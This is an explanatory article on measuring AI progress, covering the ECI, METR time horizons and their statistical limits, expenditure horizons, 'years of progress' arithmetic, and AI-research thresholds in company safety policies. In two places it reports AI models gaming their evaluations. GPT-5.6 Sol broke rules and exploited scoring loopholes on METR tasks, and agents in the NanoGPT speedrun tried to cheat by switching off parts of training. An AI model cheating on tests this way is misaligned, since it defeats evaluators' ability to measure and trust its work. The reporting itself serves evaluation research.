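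The same problem could affect the time horizon, because METR combines sets of short and long tasks. If the long tasks separate models more sharply than the short ones, the trend can steepen when the best models progress from the short set to the long one. The ECI and the time horizon might then show a break at about the same time because of how researchers built the two measures. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its straight line fits this explanation, but it fits Epoch AI's equally well. The available data aren't enough to determine which is right.

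### What a change of scale can do, and the best reply

Even a real acceleration in an index depends on its scale. An idealised version of the ECI might rise 8 points a year until it reaches 128 in April 2024, then 15 points a year. If every value up to 128 stays the same and all distances above it shrink to 8/15 of their size, the index rises 8 points a year throughout.

| Date | Original scale | New scale |
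|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 112 | 112 |
| April 2023 | 120 | 120 |
| April 2024 | 128 | 128 |
| April 2025 | 143 | 136 |
| April 2026 | 158 | 144 |

Some order-preserving change of scale will turn any series of scores that keeps rising into a straight line. This removes any acceleration but leaves every model's rank unchanged.

It is fair to object that this new scale is contrived. It bends at exactly the level that the best models had reached in April 2024, and nobody would have chosen it without already knowing about the break. But smooth and perfectly natural changes of scale can have large effects too. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rose by about 0.55 units a year and that it could be converted into a time horizon in minutes by

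time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

A steady rise of 0.55 units a year in the capability score therefore multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 annually, so the same models' progress is linear in the score but exponential in the time horizon.

The best reply is that a scale is useful if it has simple relationships with things researchers measured separately. Physicists prefer some temperature scales to others for this reason. Ho and colleagues tested the idea by fitting the conversion above to about 60% of the models in METR's data and predicting the time horizons of the rest. The capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, explained 75%, and the median among 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. Compressing the upper part of the capability scale would bend the straight-line relationship between the score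 and the logarithm of the time horizon.

This is a good reason to prefer the ECI to a single benchmark or an arbitrarily distorted scale, but it is weaker evidence that the ECI's steps are equal. Capability scores and time horizons both rose over the same years, so they would correlate strongly even if neither had equal steps. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a harder test.

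Training compute offers another check on whether equal steps mean equal progress, because Ho and colleagues did not use it to calculate capability scores. In their Llama data, the same increase in compute raised the score only 60% as much for Llama 3.1 as for Llama 2, whose models mostly score lower. If compute was equally useful in both generations, each point represents more progress higher on the scale, and the index understates the recent pace. With so few models, this is only weak evidence that unequal steps could hide a real acceleration as well as create the appearance of one.

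Predicting how well models do practical work would be a more valuable test than predicting their scores on other benchmarks. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. A record score therefore can't be read as a level of competence at work, though this result doesn't show that the index ranks models wrongly.

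Some comparisons don't require equal steps in score to mean equal progress. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in Epoch AI's September data, a level the best models had passed in March. That put it about four months behind, or roughly three to seven months allowing for the 90% interval around its score. Any scale that keeps the models in the same order gives the same lag, but whether the ECI is rising twice as fast as before depends on the scale.

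## Measuring AI by how long its tasks take people

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Working time is a more familiar unit than a point on the ECI, which has no meaning outside the index. The time horizon is not how long an AI can work alone, though people often read it that way, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

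### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person needs about 3 seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names, 9 minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and 8 hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. Every task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.

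METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and times them. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. If it has no usable times for a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates how long a person would need. An AI agent then attempts each task six to eight times, and METR records how often it succeeds.

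For each model, METR fits a curve to these success rates:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same logistic function that Epoch AI uses, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty.

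To find the 80% horizon, set the success rate to 0.8. Then (t/h)ᵝ must equal 1/4, which gives

80% horizon = h/4^(1/β)

Suppose that two models both have a 50% horizon of two hours, but β is 1 for model A and 0.6 for model B.

| Human time for the task | Success rate of model A (β = 1) | Success rate of model B (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 92% | 82% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 70% |
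| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 24 hours | 8% | 18% |

The 80% horizon is 30 minutes for model A but only 12 minutes for model B, even though B is better at day-long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons for that model of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, an almost elevenfold gap.

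*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also discusses the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, its success rate would halve each time the task length grew by a fixed amount, the half-life, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The real gaps are larger, probably because tasks that take people the same time differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

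### The series and its doubling time

METR expanded the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and called it Time Horizon 1.1. On 3 March it corrected its curve fitting by removing a penalty that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table shows some of the leading models on the new task set.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Before or after the correction |
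|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 h 46 min | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | After |
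| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | — | After |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, doubling roughly every four and a half months. The doubling time depends on which years and tasks METR includes. The following estimates all predate the correction. The first is from Kwa and colleagues, and the others are from METR (2026), published when it introduced the new task set.

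| Models released | Task set | Doubling time | Interval | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days | 166–240 days | 3.4x |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Original | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6x |
| Since 2023 | Expanded | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | Not given | 10x |
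| Since 2024 | Expanded | 89 days | Not given | 17x |

The correction should have little effect on these rates. A 20% cut to the latest model's horizon removes about a third of a doubling, and at the fastest rate in the table the horizon doubles eight times in two years. Even if the correction left earlier models unchanged, it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

The choice of tasks matters more. Switching to the expanded set shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks it drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty. But the new tasks can't explain the whole speed-up, because the doubling time also shortens on the original set when the early years are left out. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models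 for 2024 and early 2025, however, and said they had little confidence in a trend fitted to those alone.

### Where the tasks run out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the model as well as tasks that it can do. None of METR's 228 tasks takes a person longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR has timed people on 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. If it overestimated how long the longest tasks take, its horizon estimates for recent models are too long and progress in 2025 looks faster than it was.

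Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the data set only a loose upper bound on its time horizon. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the acceleration in early 2026 may be a statistical artefact. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the expanded task set as nearly saturated, and METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The published series ends with Mythos Preview.

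A few tasks can change the result substantially. When METR (2026) reviewed its methods, it recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Earlier, shorter horizons also depended on few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours that mattered for most of 2025, and their topics were public. A developer could therefore raise a model's horizon by training it on similar work, even unintentionally.

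The human times are uncertain too. METR calculated that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many that METR overestimated, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might shorten the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

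Errors in the tasks affect all models similarly, so the growth rate is more certain than any one model's horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* points out that if horizons double every seven months, even a tenfold error in every horizon would shift the predicted date of a given capability by only about two years. This reasoning holds only if horizons are off by about the same factor for short and long tasks.

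A different problem arose with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. On many tasks, it broke the rules or exploited loopholes in the scoring, and METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World gives the three horizons that METR calculated:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
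| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the runs with cheating also removes data from some of the most informative tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is nearly six years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three results a robust measurement. The highest result is 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. Even if horizons double every 89 days, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as 13 months of progress.

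The usual rule counts every run in which a model cheats as a failure. This may underestimate ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly. But a model that cheats often is less useful to an employer, even if it could have done the work. The rule therefore measures a mix of ability and willingness to do the task as asked, and the two can diverge as models improve.

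### Whether every doubling is the same size

On METR's logarithmic chart, an increase in task length from one minute to two looks the same as an increase from one month to two. Whether these are equally large improvements depends on how task length relates to difficulty for an AI.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 26 AIs on all 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs solved it, much as the ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. In METR's formula, difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. The fitted curve follows this pattern over most of the range but is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which means tasks within that range are about equally hard for AIs.

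Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check the curve, Nguyen and Fithian used it to predict results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Its predictions were better than those of a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4's generation, and the two methods nearly agree for the most capable models.

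This is less of a problem for METR's chart than it first appears. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's underlying ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. Because METR fits a straight relationship to the whole range of tasks, its estimates reflect performance on all of them, and the flat stretch has little effect. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its values in minutes are wrong.

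The relationship may not stay close to a straight line for tasks longer than a day. Month-long projects usually involve other people, while all of METR's tasks are self-contained. Thomas Kwa, writing on the method's limits for METR (2026), asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the AI can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the person's job with no supervision. METR has no tasks that involve working with a person over several exchanges, so its data can't show which meaning is right.

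Later doublings might also become easier. An AI that could do everything a person can do would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be too long for it. A finite improvement in ability would then take the horizon from some number of hours to infinity, so doublings would have to come faster and faster at some point. Kwa finds this argument good but notes there is little evidence on when the speedup would start or how sharp it would be.

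An AI with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as useful. Even if it needs half as many human interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Kwa says that estimating how much longer horizons speed up research would require detailed records of how much time people spend writing prompts, waiting for results and checking them.

### The dispute over the 50% bar

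After METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected to the chart's 50% success standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls the standard arbitrary, argues that few employers would accept an assistant who fails at half of the assigned work, and says that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI. He also rejects the claim that Mythos "broke" the chart, since METR's tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required success rates of 80% or 95%.

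METR agrees that people shouldn't delegate every task shorter than the 50% horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to detect. But if people can check results quickly, an agent that succeeds half the time can still save them a lot of work, because they can discard the failures and run it again.

The choice of success rate originally made little difference to the trend. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80%, compared with 207 days at 50%. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, which put it 14 to 18 months behind the 50% horizon. The similar doubling times rebut the claim that the exponential growth came from choosing a low bar, but they don't address Marcus's point about what current systems can reliably do.

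The gap has since widened. METR's corrected results for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, only a tenth of its 50% horizon. Part of this gap comes from the logistic curve used to calculate the horizons. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, which cut the gap to about a factor of four.

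Requiring 80% success also makes less use of METR's hardest tasks than Marcus suggests. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, which determine the horizons at every success rate. An improvement on very long tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon even if the model does no worse on shorter ones. Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR has 228 tasks in total, so nobody knows how quickly the 99% horizon is growing.

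### Horizons on real work

Reliability is only one difference between METR's tests and a job. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks require no cooperation and rarely penalize mistakes or limit resources, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. The choice of people matters, because contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve some problems from METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. AI agents did about as well on these problems as METR's method predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than it predicted from the staff's.

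A 12-hour horizon therefore describes work that would take a capable newcomer 12 hours, while someone who knows the project might finish it in one or two. Familiarity saves proportionally more time on short tasks, because newcomers spend much of their time reading the code, so the measured growth rate also depends on whose times are used. This probably helps explain why METR found a doubling time of only about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose human times assume an engineer who already knows the code.

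Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technologist and writer Ramez Naam argued from AI companies' internal data that the gap is much larger. He used records published by OpenAI and Google of how often their agents succeeded at real internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, he found a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for failures that weren't the agent's fault, such as those caused by unsolvable requests or broken tools.

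Naam compared these with what METR's chart would predict. Since METR has not measured the newest models, he used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. This gave predictions of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its horizon, and six hours for Google, 41 times its horizon. The prediction from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of a rapid takeoff in AI abilities, was more than 100 times too high. Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicts.

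The difference between newcomers and experienced staff could explain much of the 33-fold gap. If it accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, a factor of about 2 to 7 remains. Messier work could account for some of that. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored their work. The prediction may also be too high, because it extends the relationship between ECI and horizon to models that METR has not measured.

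Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would soon close even a large gap, so his claim about slower growth matters more. OpenAI's success rates for March and October (23% and 46% on tasks of two to four hours, 13% and 35% on tasks of four to eight) allow a rough check. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths and fitting METR's formula to each month's two rates gives

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
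|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, within the range of METR's estimates, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam's conclusion about slow growth may therefore apply to reliable work but not to work that agents complete half the time. The 80% figures are much less certain, because they depend on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to about 15 minutes. Two points for each month are also too few to test whether the curve has the right shape.

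Real work also changes as the tools improve. Staff who trust their agents more may give them harder problems of the same length, and success rates would then understate the improvement. A fixed set of tasks avoids this, but developers can train their models to do well on it. On METR's tasks, agents improved about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half. But few of those tasks are as messy as a real research project, so this is limited evidence against Naam. He credits METR with working on more realistic benchmarks, including in a report it released on the day of his post.

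### Replacing hours with dollars

A time horizon includes neither the cost of running the agent nor the value of a partial success. METR's "expenditure horizon" measures both in dollars. It is the budget at which a human researcher and an AI agent can each achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

METR estimated how much human work goes into improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active participants and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods produced estimates of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% speed-up, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

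The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run, including the cost of their experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

If human work continues to buy a 1% speed-up for every $2,500, then $3,300, the highest value, would buy about 1.3%. An agent with that horizon would achieve the same speed-up on the same budget. With a larger budget, the agent would gain little more, while people would keep improving the record at their usual rate.

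These horizons are far smaller than METR's estimate of $250,000 for all the human effort in the contest. They are also very uncertain, because they depend on the price of human work. At $2,500 for each successive 1%, the contest's 33-fold speed-up would have cost nearly $900,000, more than three times METR's total. Earlier improvements were presumably cheaper, since participants tried the easiest ideas first. The agents started after 78 records, when those ideas were gone.

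The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, though he considered most of them just changes to settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end, so METR still had to check results by hand.

Measuring an expenditure horizon doesn't require ever longer tasks, because researchers can keep raising the budget. But a fall in the price of running a model or a rise in researchers' wages would lengthen the horizon without any gain in ability. METR's experiment covered only agents working alone. Researchers usually work with AI, deciding when to use it and which of its ideas to pursue. METR says measuring this would take a controlled comparison of the same researchers with and without AI.

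## "Years of progress" as a unit

Forecasters and companies often convert capability scores, time horizons and efficiency gains into years of progress:

years of progress = (level at the end − level at the start)/baseline rate

Dividing the result by the number of calendar years that passed gives a progress multiplier. For example, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR's trend line for Anthropic's version of the index (AECI) has risen about 29 points a year since October 2025. The earlier rate was roughly 15 points a year, so one calendar year at the new rate equals about 1.9 years of progress at the earlier rate.

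A result given in "years of progress" depends on the quantity measured and the baseline. Both have varied a great deal since the unit came into use, as has the method of counting.

### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the unit in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), long before anyone measured progress in large language models. He predicted that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate", because the rate was doubling every decade. He also applied the unit to a Nobel laureate's forecast that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but expected that much progress in 25 calendar years.

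His total is easy to reproduce. If each decade runs at the rate it reaches by its end, the first decade contains 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80, and the tenth 10,240. The sum is 20,460. But a rate that doubles every ten years doesn't jump to its new value at the start of each decade. If it rises smoothly, the century contains

(10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years of progress

| | Kurzweil's figure | Rate jumps each decade | Rate rises smoothly |
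|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 21st century | 20,000 years | 20,460 years | 14,800 years |
| Calendar time for the first 100 years of progress | 25 years | 25 years | 30 years |
| Progress in the 20th century | 25 years | 20 years | 14 years |

Kurzweil's later article *Reinventing humanity* lowers his estimate of the 20th century's progress to about 20 years' worth. These discrepancies matter less than the problem of what he was counting.

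*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, points out that if progress doubles every decade, it grows by 7% a year. This would also mean that humanity made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the previous million years. The post rejects this as impossible by any reasonable definition of progress, such as growth in knowledge or well-being.

This objection's arithmetic is right, but whether the implication is absurd depends on what is doubling. Any quantity that keeps doubling grows more in its latest doubling than in its entire earlier history. That is unremarkable for computing power but hard to believe for human understanding. Kurzweil's "paradigm shift rate" has no agreed measurement, so nobody can check which case applies.

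Even for computing power, the measured pace of progress depends on whether someone counts absolute increases or doublings. Kurzweil notes that it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second per thousand dollars, and that by 2001 the industry was adding that much every day. That is an enormous speedup in absolute terms, but absolute increases grow every year even when the doubling time is constant. Most AI researchers count doublings or points on a roughly logarithmic scale, so steady exponential growth gives them one year of progress per year. Kurzweil's 20,000 years and METR's two years are therefore measured on different scales.

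Kurzweil also claimed that the doubling time was getting shorter. He found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years in the early 20th century and every year by 2001. Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since the early 2010s is a doubling every 2.5 years. The two series cover different machines, but taken at face value, they imply that a recent decade brought only as much hardware progress as four years at the 2001 rate.

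The unit is also easy to misquote. A summary in *Kurzweil's Law* of a talk by Kurzweil (2005) equates the changes of the next 90 years with those of the last 10,000. In his model, however, all past progress equals only about 14 years at the current rate, and people would match it within a decade. Ten thousand years of progress at today's rate is therefore several hundred times as much as the last 10,000 years produced.

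### Compressed decades and centuries

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as a yardstick for future progress. He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude over those four years. He treated "unhobbling" separately, meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training it to follow instructions. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of about that size by the end of 2027.

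His estimate corresponds to growth of 13x to 32x a year, so anyone with data on compute and algorithms can test it. The comparison with schoolchildren is much weaker evidence because it rests on one past jump, which can't show that another five orders of magnitude would change ability as much.

Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He equated that decade with a gain of about five orders of magnitude, or roughly 3x a year. But much of that growth depended on larger training runs. Forethought estimated growth of 1.9x a year for a fixed compute budget, which would give only 2.8 orders of magnitude in a decade. "A decade of algorithmic progress" could therefore mean a gain of 100,000-fold or about 600-fold, depending on whether compute also grows.

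Dario Amodei's "compressed 21st century" uses a different baseline, the time human biologists would have taken to make the same discoveries without powerful AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that such AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. His central claim is a tenfold speed-up, though his ranges allow anything from 5 to 20 times. Nobody will observe the future without such AI, so even in hindsight people could only estimate how many years it had saved.

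In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered a century of technological progress in a decade. They imagined the developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, with the first Moon landing less than five years after the start. The example makes the unit concrete because readers know what happened in that century. The speed worries MacAskill and Moorhouse because governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each invention, while elections and court cases would not become ten times faster.

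A century of past progress equals a century of progress at the 2025 rate only if the pace was constant throughout. Fitting a hundred years of progress at today's rate into ten requires a pace that averages ten times today's, but the pace can vary within the decade. If it started at today's level and grew exponentially, it would have to double about every 23 months and would reach 37 times today's level by the end. A decade could therefore contain a century of progress even if little acceleration was visible at the start.

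### The unit in company safety rules

A safety rule needs a more precise baseline than a forecast does, because people have to apply it. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that AI developers have identified automating AI research as a capability to monitor, because it might compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. Several companies have written versions of this idea into their safety policies.

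The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold of two years of progress within one year, based on the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. The company measured progress by the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, which it estimated had grown about 35x a year. The threshold was therefore growth of 35², or roughly 1,000x, in one year.

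This has the advantage of producing a number, but the number depends heavily on the baseline estimate. If effective compute had actually grown 15x a year, two years of progress would be a factor of 225. A company that waited for a factor of 1,000 would then not have acted until it had made about 2.6 years of progress in one year.

According to Cotra, the version in effect since July 2026 instead requires overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

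OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses a higher multiple in its "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches this threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can bring about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The lower "High" threshold concerns labour instead of pace, and compares the model's effect with giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

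Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 is less specific. One of its thresholds applies if a model has helped accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates.

| Policy | Baseline | Measure of progress | Required speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Average, early 2018 to early 2024 | Effective compute of the world's most capable model | 2x |
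| Anthropic, July 2026 | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Overall capabilities | 2x, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 2024 | Generational improvement in models | 5x, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Historical rates | AI progress | "Substantially" faster |

The multiples in the last column can't be compared directly. OpenAI's baseline year includes the arrival of reasoning models, when progress was probably faster than the 2018 to 2024 average. OpenAI's unit is also hard to apply, because companies decide what to release as a new generation and generations differ in size.

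Anthropic's newer baseline is better for detecting automation. The pace on the public ECI nearly doubled in 2024, before AI agents could do much research, so an ordinary technical breakthrough might have triggered a rule based on the older average. But the new wording requires someone to decide when AI began to contribute much. If the period before that ends in early 2024, the fastest sustained rate on the public index is about 8 points a year, and 16 would meet the pace condition. If it also includes the faster period that followed, the requirement is about 30 points a year. The best public models have improved by roughly 15 points a year since 2024, which is almost the required pace under the first reading and about half of it under the second.

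### What has to stay constant

All these uses depend on a stable rate of progress during the reference period. If most of the progress came from one jump, the average rate does not describe the months before or after it. Infobae reports that METR gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times for Anthropic's acceleration on the benchmark index, equivalent to 1.5 to 2.8 years of progress in one year. This interval applies to a particular reference period and does not account for how the result would change with a different one.

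The measure must also mean the same thing in both periods. A saturated benchmark fails this condition, and the ECI meets it only if equal numbers of points represent equal progress.

Growth in inputs is easier to account for. Suppose a forecaster counts the earlier example's 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute as one year of progress. If growth in training compute then slows from fivefold to twofold a year because companies can't keep raising their spending, while algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute grows only sixfold, and

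ln 6/ln 15 = 1.79/2.71 ≈ 0.66

A calendar year now contains about eight months of progress, even though researchers are discovering better algorithms as fast as ever. Conversely, a company that suddenly buys more chips could record two years of progress in one year without improving its research. Analysts measuring the effect of automated research must therefore subtract the effect of compute, or compare periods in which compute grew at similar rates.

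### Multiplying one acceleration by another

The public ECI rose about 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before. METR found that Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the period before. Multiplying the two gives 3.6, which suggests that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as 3.6 years at the pace of 2022 or 2023 would have produced. Accounting only for METR's interval gives a range of 2.9 to 5.3.

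The multiplication is valid only if both ratios refer to the same series, or if the two series moved together in the period they share. Written out, the calculation is

(Anthropic now/Anthropic in 2024–25) × (frontier in 2024–25/frontier before)

and the middle terms cancel only if Anthropic's pace in 2024–25, measured on the same scale, was the same as the frontier's.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that this condition fails. The 2024 break came from OpenAI's models, which took over the frontier and pulled its trend upward. Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, so no company's pace quadrupled.

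An invented example illustrates how much this matters. In it, the frontier rose 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, while Anthropic rose 11 points a year until late 2025 and 21 afterwards.

| Pace of 21 points a year compared with | Years of progress per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own earlier pace, 11 | 1.9 |
| The frontier before April 2024, 8 | 2.6 |
| The frontier after April 2024, 15 | 1.4 |
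| Product of the two accelerations | 3.6 |

The first three ratios are all sensible comparisons, but the product of 3.6 does not describe either series. Anthropic calculates its scores partly from internal benchmarks, so a point on its index need not equal a point on the public one. This limits what can be concluded from the actual Anthropic index rising about 15 points a year before its acceleration, apparently matching the public frontier. nostalgebraist avoids this problem by using the public index for both companies, though the data for individual companies are sparse.

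The exact start of the baseline matters less for the single claim about Anthropic. If Anthropic's index was close to a straight line before October 2025, METR's two starting dates and Cotra's baseline of the preceding twelve months all give about the same rate. The rates would differ substantially for the public frontier, whose slope changed partway through the period.

Time horizons have the same problem. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from 2026, estimates that they grew about 3x a year before 2024 and about 10x a year since. That is a change from 1.6 doublings a year to 3.3, so one recent year has as many doublings as about 2.1 earlier years. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly raise the share of compute they use for reinforcement learning. If that prediction is right, the years since 2024 are a poor baseline too, and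 a later return to normal would look like a slowdown.

### Eight months of progress in two

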